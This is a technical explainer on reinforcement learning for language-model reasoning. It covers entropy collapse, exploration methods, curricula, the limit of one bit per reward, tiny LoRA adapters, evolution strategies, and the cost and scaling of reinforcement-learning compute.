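A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has an entropy of 0.06. Researchers call it entropy collapse when the average entropy over all positions falls close to zero early in training.

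*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes the cause as a feedback loop. Rewarding successful answers concentrates probability on them, so the model explores less, finds fewer new successes, and reinforces an even narrower set. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.3 and by method B with probability 0.1. If each method has its own logit, the expected update to that logit is the method's probability times its advantage, which is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B. Both methods are correct, but A's logit grows faster on average because the model samples A more often. The resulting preference for A is harmless on problems that A solves, but it can carry over to problems that only B solves.

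Low entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the pretrained model's, the trained model did slightly better over many attempts, but still worse than the pretrained model. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that entropy predicts performance poorly on most benchmarks, and that performance can keep improving without entropy falling.

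### Keeping the answers varied

The simplest exploration bonus adds the entropy to the training objective, which rewards the model for staying uncertain. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a bonus weight of 0.005 prevented collapse better than 0.001 and led to better test scores. Sampling at a higher temperature during training only delays the collapse, according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

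Other methods change which tokens or problems the model learns from. *UloRL* (2025) does not train on the tokens in a correct answer that the model already predicts with high confidence, since raising their probability further mainly makes the alternatives less likely. With this change, entropy rose during training in all three models tested, instead of falling as it had before.

The evidence is mixed on whether penalizing a model for moving away from the pretrained model preserves variety. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, Pass@1 stayed about the same and Pass@128 fell considerably. In Vassoyan and colleagues' experiments on addition, the standard penalty kept pulling the model back towards its old choices at the tokens where it had to learn something new.

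Chen, Zheng and colleagues concentrate training on problems where all or nearly all of the eight sampled answers failed. With a group baseline, a group of all-wrong answers would produce no gradient. They instead give every wrong answer a reward of −1, which lowers its probability and leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't tried.

| Benchmark | Pretrained: Pass@1 / Pass@256 | After this training: Pass@1 / Pass@256 |
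|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% / 96.2% | 75.6% / 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% / 80.9% | 37.1% / 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% / 53.3% | 9.9% / 63.3% |

Plain REINFORCE lost 9.8 points at 256 attempts on OlympiadBench and 8.5 on MinervaMath, so the method prevents most of that loss. The evidence that it expands the range of problems the model can solve is much weaker, because the only clear gain, on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems. The method's Pass@1 was also lower than GRPO's on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025.

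### Curricula and hints

A curriculum starts with problems that the model sometimes solves and moves on to harder ones as it improves. Suppose a model gets each operation right with probability 0.7. It solves 0.7% of problems with 14 operations but only 0.08% of problems with 20. If practice on the 14-operation problems raises its accuracy per operation to 0.9, its pass rate on the 20-operation problems rises to 12%, although it has never practised them. No step in those solutions is new, so whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition.

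A hint shortens the problem instead. If the same model starts with the first 10 of the 20 operations done correctly, its pass rate rises from 0.08% to 2.8%. A teacher can also write a complete solution for the model to imitate. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions did better than its pretrained version at every number of attempts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combine a curriculum with a few teacher solutions. Their method repeats three steps:

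1. Sample each training problem up to 256 times with each of three random seeds, and grade its difficulty by how soon a correct answer appears.
2. Train the model to imitate teacher solutions to 20 problems, ten that it barely solves and ten just beyond its reach.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes many hard ones but still earns enough rewards.

After three rounds with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, average Pass@256 on three maths tests was 9.8 points above that of the starting models. Plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed a problem in all 256 attempts in 538 cases, and 226 of these became solvable. That would have left 312 unsolved cases, but there were 350, so the models must have become unable to solve 38 that they could solve before.

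The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the teacher's solutions and how much from the curriculum. Some starting scores were also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model, solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 at the first attempt. Many of its answers were probably cut off or badly formatted, and fixing those problems would raise its score without teaching it any new reasoning.

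### More suitable text before reinforcement learning

Mid-training continues next-token training on text close to the later tasks, so that correct answers are less rare when reinforcement learning begins. Zhang, Neubig and Yue compared different splits of a fixed amount of computation between the two stages. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, using both stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Spending 80% of the computation on reinforcement learning worked best for these hard problems, while spending 20% gave a better Pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

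A little pretraining text about a new context can be enough for reinforcement learning to transfer a model's skills to it. The same team tested this in another experiment, using problems set in an unfamiliar context, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that context made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skills. When it made up 1%, with only simple two-operation examples, reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

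Earlier training can also reduce how much reinforcement learning adds. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both Pass@1 and Pass@32 when it started from a pretraining checkpoint. When the model had first imitated correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly improved Pass@1, probably because the model could already produce those answers in some of its samples. The best Pass@32 came from training one copy of the model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, then averaging the two.

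## How much does each episode teach, and what does it cost?

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 episodes to produce each success. Each episode uses computing time whether or not the model learns from it. The total computing time for training therefore depends on how much the model can learn from one reward and how long it takes to generate the text that comes before it.

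### One bit at most

Information theory measures a message by how much it reduces uncertainty. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If a sampled answer is correct with probability p, its reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.88 bits at the running example's pass rate of 0.3, and only 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1%. At 1%, a failure is almost certain beforehand, so it contains hardly any news. A success contains 6.6 bits, but it comes once in 100 episodes.

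The philosopher Toby Ord compared this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each next token, but Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining because much of any text is predictable. He also estimates that an episode had over 10,000 tokens when OpenAI trained o1, and that an agent's episode could have a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour or two.

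| Episode | Pass rate | Most bits per token | Pretraining's 3 bits, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answer, 1,000 tokens | 0.3 | 0.0009 | 3,400 |
| Maths answer, 1,000 tokens | 0.01 | 0.00008 | 37,000 |
| Long reasoning, 10,000 tokens | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| Software repair, 17,800 tokens | 0.3 | 0.00005 | 61,000 |
| Long agent task, 1,000,000 tokens | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 3,000,000 |

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made the same argument but focused more on the pass rate. Suppose the answer is a single token that the model gets right once in 100,000 attempts. Seeing the correct token provides −log<sub>2</sub> p, or 16.6 bits, while a reward for one guess provides about 0.0002. Patel also assumes that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing. A model that improves from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 then uses three quarters of its computing while its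 pass rate is below 1%, where a reward provides less than 0.08 bits.

### Bits about the goal

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, replied in July 2026 that the count leaves out what the bits are about. Most of the information in the next token concerns wording and incidental facts, whereas the reward is about exactly what the developers want, so a few bits of it can improve the model substantially. Millidge pointed out that models often improve within tens to thousands of updates, which is hard to explain if the number of bits determines how fast they learn.

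Patel (2026) discussed the question with Millidge and two other researchers in September, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that Millidge gave much of the credit to mid-training, which had already brought models 80% of the way to their final state.

A training signal that carries little information can be as useful as one that carries much more. Suppose a model chooses at random between two methods, only one of which works. One reward is enough to identify the right method, which raises the pass rate from 50% to 100%. A 1,000-token written solution would also identify it, but it contains about 1,000 bits, by the estimate of one bit per token in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. Only one of those bits is needed to identify the method, and the rest concern how the solution is written.

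Millidge also points out that imitating the model's own correct answers usually works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation has a training target at every token. This argument is weaker, because the model wrote those answers itself, so the only new information is which ones the checker accepted. With fresh samples, this kind of imitation is the policy gradient without a baseline, since it adds up g over the correct answers and ignores the rest.

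Ord had already warned that the figures are ceilings and that much text on the internet has little value for any task. The remaining part of Ord's argument is the hypothesis that reinforcement learning may produce deep skill in the trained tasks and fewer gains elsewhere. The evidence for this is mixed. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma models the same maths training, and the models changed in opposite directions on many tasks outside maths. But when the same team trained Gemma to imitate 40,000 written maths solutions, Gemma got worse in all the other areas they tested. Imitation provides a signal at every token, so such a signal doesn't guarantee breadth, and the variety of pretraining text may matter more.

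### What the bound limits

Thinking Machines gives a short proof of the ceiling. The REINFORCE update from one episode is the advantage times g. The vector g depends only on the model and the sampled answer, so the training program could compute it before running the checker. The update can therefore contain no more information about the reward function than the advantage does:

$$I(\text{update};\, \text{reward function} \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{advantage})$$

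Here I is the information that the update contains about the reward function, given everything that happened earlier in training. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a fixed baseline, the right-hand side is at most one bit, however large the model is.

The bound doesn't limit how much behaviour changes, because that single bit decides whether an update to billions of weights makes a sampled answer more or less likely. The bound also applies only to this kind of update, so a method that also trained the model to predict its tools' outputs could learn more from the same episode. Partial credit raises the bound too, though Ord doubts that a finely graded score would add more than a few useful bits.

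A model can improve a lot from little reward information. In the first 150 steps of Yue, Chen and colleagues' GRPO run, the model wrote 153,600 answers, and its accuracy on new problems rose from 10% to 25%. The rewards for those answers carried at most one bit each, or 19 kilobytes in total. Thinking Machines counts 5.3 million episodes in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. At the same limit of one bit per episode, its rewards carried at most 0.7 megabytes.

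Pretraining also falls far short of its ceiling. Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (weights) and that OpenAI trained it on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. Thinking Machines cites a finding that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so GPT-4 could retain only about 0.2 of the 3 bits in each token. The gap between the two kinds of training is still enormous, but it is smaller for what a model can keep than for what it receives.

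### Low-rank adapters

If reinforcement learning provides so little information, a small change to the weights should be able to hold the result. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it possible to test this. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where γ is a fixed scale. The rank is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

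Thinking Machines compared adapters with full training in reinforcement learning on two sets of maths problems. It used Llama-3.1-8B because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves maths, which would make it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training. In a longer run with Qwen3-8B-Base and answers of up to 8,192 tokens, adapters of several ranks also followed almost the same learning curve as full training. When the models were trained to imitate large sets of written answers, low-rank adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

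LoRA's match with full training depended on adapting all layers. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse, even when they had as many parameters. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full training. LoRA needs roughly two thirds as much arithmetic per training pass as full training, so it can save computing as well as memory. *Tina* used LoRA to turn a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a reasoning model that performed about as well as others built on the same base, at a tiny fraction of their cost.

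These results fit the one-bit argument but don't test it strictly. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B still has 3 million parameters, and one of the training runs provided at most 320,000 bits. A stricter test needs an adapter too small to store all the information the rewards could provide.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built adapters that small in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the main directions of each weight matrix and mixes them using fixed random matrices. Training sets only the strength of each mixture, and all layers can share the same few strengths.

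Training 13 parameters with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the school maths test GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Training on written solutions gave only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

The rewards in this experiment could have carried up to 90,000 bits, at one bit per answer, with four answers to each of 7,500 problems over three passes. But 13 parameters of 16 bits each can store only 208 bits, so whatever the model gained must fit into that space, given the original weights and the random matrices.

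Morris and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning over training on written solutions much as Millidge does. A reward separates the features of an answer that matter from those that don't, while a model trained to imitate solutions has to use capacity on both. The written solutions also came from another source, so the model may have needed some capacity to adopt an unfamiliar style.

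Part of the gain on GSM8K probably didn't come from better reasoning. In a second experiment with a different prompt format, the same model scored 88% before training and 92% after training 13 parameters. The lower starting score of 76% may therefore reflect answers in the wrong format. Gains were larger on harder tests. The table shows averages over six maths tests, including GSM8K.

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
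|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 to 16 | 37.1% | 50.1% | not tested |
| 196 to 252 | 45.0% | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 100,000 to 130,000 | 46.9% | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| All | 48.0% | 55.2% | 59.5% |

With 196 parameters, the 7B instruct model got 87% of the benefit of full training, but the maths model got only 29%. The instruct model had already learned to follow instructions, so a small adjustment may have been enough. The maths model had more to gain, and its best results needed more parameters. Qwen also needed fewer parameters than Llama to reach each level of accuracy, perhaps because its pretraining data included similar problems. The experiments show that training very few parameters can bring out an existing ability, but not that 13 parameters are enough to learn a new one.

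### Noise on every weight

Evolution strategies change all the weights but learn from very few numbers per update. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this procedure:

1. Make N = 30 copies of the model and add random noise of size σ to every weight of each copy.
2. Have every copy answer the same problems, always choosing its most likely token, and average its rewards.
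3. Subtract the mean score of the copies and divide by the standard deviation, which gives each copy i a weight Z<sub>i</sub>.
4. Change the original weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here ε<sub>i</sub> is the noise of copy i before scaling by σ, and α is the step size. The procedure needs no backward pass and no credit assignment between tokens. Random sampling happens once per copy instead of once per token, so longer answers don't add sampling noise.

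Qiu and colleagues got better results on Countdown by searching among a model's weights than with PPO or GRPO, using the same number of evaluated problems for each method. The number of weights had seemed to rule this out, because earlier theory suggested that the difficulty of such a search grows with the square of that number, and earlier experiments had used 10,000 or more copies of much smaller models.

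| Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In most cases, evolution strategies matched the other methods' accuracy with less than 20% as many evaluations. The smallest model hardly ever earned a reward, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from, but evolution strategies could change the model's weights to produce copies that succeeded more often. The comparison may overstate the advantage of evolution strategies, because He, Luo and colleagues reported policy-gradient scores of 85% to 91% on Countdown. Their puzzles and training lengths may have differed, however.

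### Why worse copies can improve the model

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that training can continue to improve a model even when all 30 copies do worse than the original. In a simplified model with d weights, they split the update into a useful part along the true gradient and a noise part at right angles to it:

$$\text{useful part} = \alpha, \qquad \text{noise part} = \alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

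For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the noise part of the update is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. The update still helps because it is much shorter than the noise added to each copy. Dailey and colleagues used σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005, which makes it about 9% as long. If the damage from random changes grows with the square of their length, the update does 1/120 as much damage as the noise added to a copy.

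Suppose the noise lowers the accuracy of each of the 30 copies by 12 percentage points, plus or minus about one point depending on how well its noise lines up with the gradient. Every copy then scores well below the original, but the update still improves the model by about 0.4 points, because its useful part raises accuracy by about half a point and the damage lowers it by only 0.1 points.

The experiments fit this account. When the noise was a quarter or a tenth as large, more copies beat the original, but the trained model improved less because the differences between the copies were harder to measure. Moving the model toward only the best copy, with the step scaled down to the length of a normal update, also worked less well than combining all 30.

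Dailey and colleagues used a population of only 30 copies, but they tested each copy on 800 problems at each of 500 updates. That makes 12 million answers, more than twice as many as in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The answers were much shorter than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, since one of the tasks was a Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid.

*Hyper-ES (2026)* argues that because so little of each update is useful, the weights drift far from the pretrained model. By the formulas above, 500 updates would move them sideways by about twice the length of one copy's noise. The useful part of the updates makes up for the damage on the training task, but nothing protects the model's other abilities. However, when Qiu and colleagues trained a model to answer briefly, evolution strategies changed its output probabilities less than GRPO did for a similar reward.

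Some tasks may need even fewer copies. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning (2026)* reports that two are enough when rewards are 0 or 1, if step 3 no longer divides by the standard deviation. With two copies, that division always produces weights of +1 and −1, so a meaningless difference in score counts as much as a large one. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale (2025)* finds that pretraining, however, needs large populations, which is to be expected if pretraining has to supply far more information.

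*Neural Thickets (2026)* argues that useful changes are common near pretrained weights, which may explain the small populations. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models (2026)* tested this claim by adding random noise to the weights 300 times, keeping the 20 best versions and testing them on new problems. For 12 of 18 models, the search found versions that were better at GSM8K, though on average only a fifth of the 20 kept their advantage. Choosing one version out of 300 takes about eight bits of information.

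In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the model's output logits. This worked at least as well as perturbing the weights on most reasoning tasks. The gains may therefore come simply from producing varied answers, selecting among them and voting. This is a strong objection to the claim that weight noise uncovers hidden experts, but it matters less for evolution strategies because they produce a single improved model.

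### Why writing costs more than reading

A language model does about the same arithmetic for each token whether it reads or writes, but writing takes much longer. The GPU has to load the model's weights from memory for every pass, and the model needs one pass for each token it writes but only one to read a whole text.

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. An H100, a common GPU for training, loads about 3.35 terabytes per second and does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at full speed. Loading the weights takes about 4 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.014 milliseconds. The GPU can process all the tokens of an existing answer together, but to generate an answer it has to load the weights again for each token. It could therefore process a single 1,000-token answer in about 14 milliseconds but would need over 4 seconds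 to generate it, about 300 times as long.

Generation software recovers much of the loss by writing hundreds of answers at once, so each loading of the weights serves all of them. But every answer needs its own store of intermediate results, which grows with the answer's length, so fewer long answers fit into memory at once. GPUs also sit partly idle while the longest episodes finish.

The research group Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a GPU's peak speed and reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20%. Reinforcement learning also does about a third more arithmetic per token, because training on a token takes as much arithmetic as three forward passes, and generating it takes one more. At the midpoints of Epoch's ranges, a reinforcement learning token costs about 2.7 times as much as a pretraining token. This is small compared with the factors of thousands in the first table,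 so most of the gap in information per dollar comes from the length of the episodes.

Scoring can add to the cost of training, especially when another language model does it. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) therefore recommends reporting the costs of generation, weight updates and scoring separately. Two runs with the same total cost can divide it very differently. A larger model also gets fewer episodes or updates for the same money.

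### Curves from 400,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question of what additional computing buys. They described the pass rate R after an amount of computing C with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R<sub>0</sub> is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. For example, with R<sub>0</sub> = 0.35, A = 0.61, B = 1 and C<sub>mid</sub> = 5,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate reaches 0.48 after 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.586 after 50,000 and 0.598 after 100,000. The second 50,000 GPU-hours add only about one percentage point.

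Their longest run used ScaleRL, a combination of methods, to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to pass rates from the first half of the run closely predicted those from the second half. The pass rates were measured on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve doesn't directly predict performance on other tasks.

The loss and the precision of the output layer affected the ceiling, as described earlier. The table lists other changes.

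| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A larger mixture-of-experts model | Higher ceiling; passed the 8B model with a sixth of its training compute |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Leaving out prompts whose answers all earned the same reward | Higher ceiling |
| Dropping prompts once the model solved 90% of attempts | Higher ceiling |
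| Generating and training at the same time | Faster, with about the same ceiling |
| Different ways of scaling the advantage | Little difference |
| 8 to 32 answers per prompt, with the same total | Little difference |

Short tests can favour the wrong method because small batches and short answers look better at first. The effect of one choice also depends on the others. When Khatri and colleagues removed single components from the finished ScaleRL recipe, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Three repetitions of the same recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling, so differences smaller than that are weak evidence that one version is better.

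Cheng and colleagues tested whether such curves predict results in other areas. They took the first 200 steps of two runs, one on maths alone and one on maths and code, and fitted both the S-shaped curve and a simpler one in which each doubling of computing adds the same number of points. Both curves fitted almost perfectly. The researchers then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing. The maths run stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the maths and code run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

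Predictions were reliable for maths but weaker for coding and planning, so the early part of a run may not show whether a ceiling is near. A fitted value of A is most credible when the run has already begun to level off.

### The share spent on reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues estimate was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Over 5.3 million episodes, that averages about 68 seconds of GPU time for each reward, which provides at most one bit of information.

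That share now looks small. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok-3 to Grok-4. Ten times R1-Zero's figure would be 37.5% of its pretraining compute. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the base model. This is a second-hand report from a marketing agency, and it concerns a specialised model.

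Published compute totals don't show how much went to each stage of training. For example, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Epoch AI considers the public data on scaling reinforcement learning thin, and thinks reinforcement learning has probably become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3. Costs are still rising, however. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that complete training of this kind at the frontier is moving out of reach for groups without large budgets, as pretraining had by early 2023.

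Researchers have also begun to study what share of computing should go to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training (2026)* divided fixed computing budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at the smallest budget to 32% at the largest. At small budgets, starting reinforcement learning earlier didn't make up for a weaker pretrained model.

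*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines (2026)* reaches a partly different result in a simple mathematical model. Pretraining gets the largest share of the budget, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the total budget and then falls. Both studies are far from the scale of commercial models, so their percentages may not apply there. But in both studies, a small budget should go mostly to pretraining, which makes sense if rewards carry almost no information until the model succeeds reasonably often.
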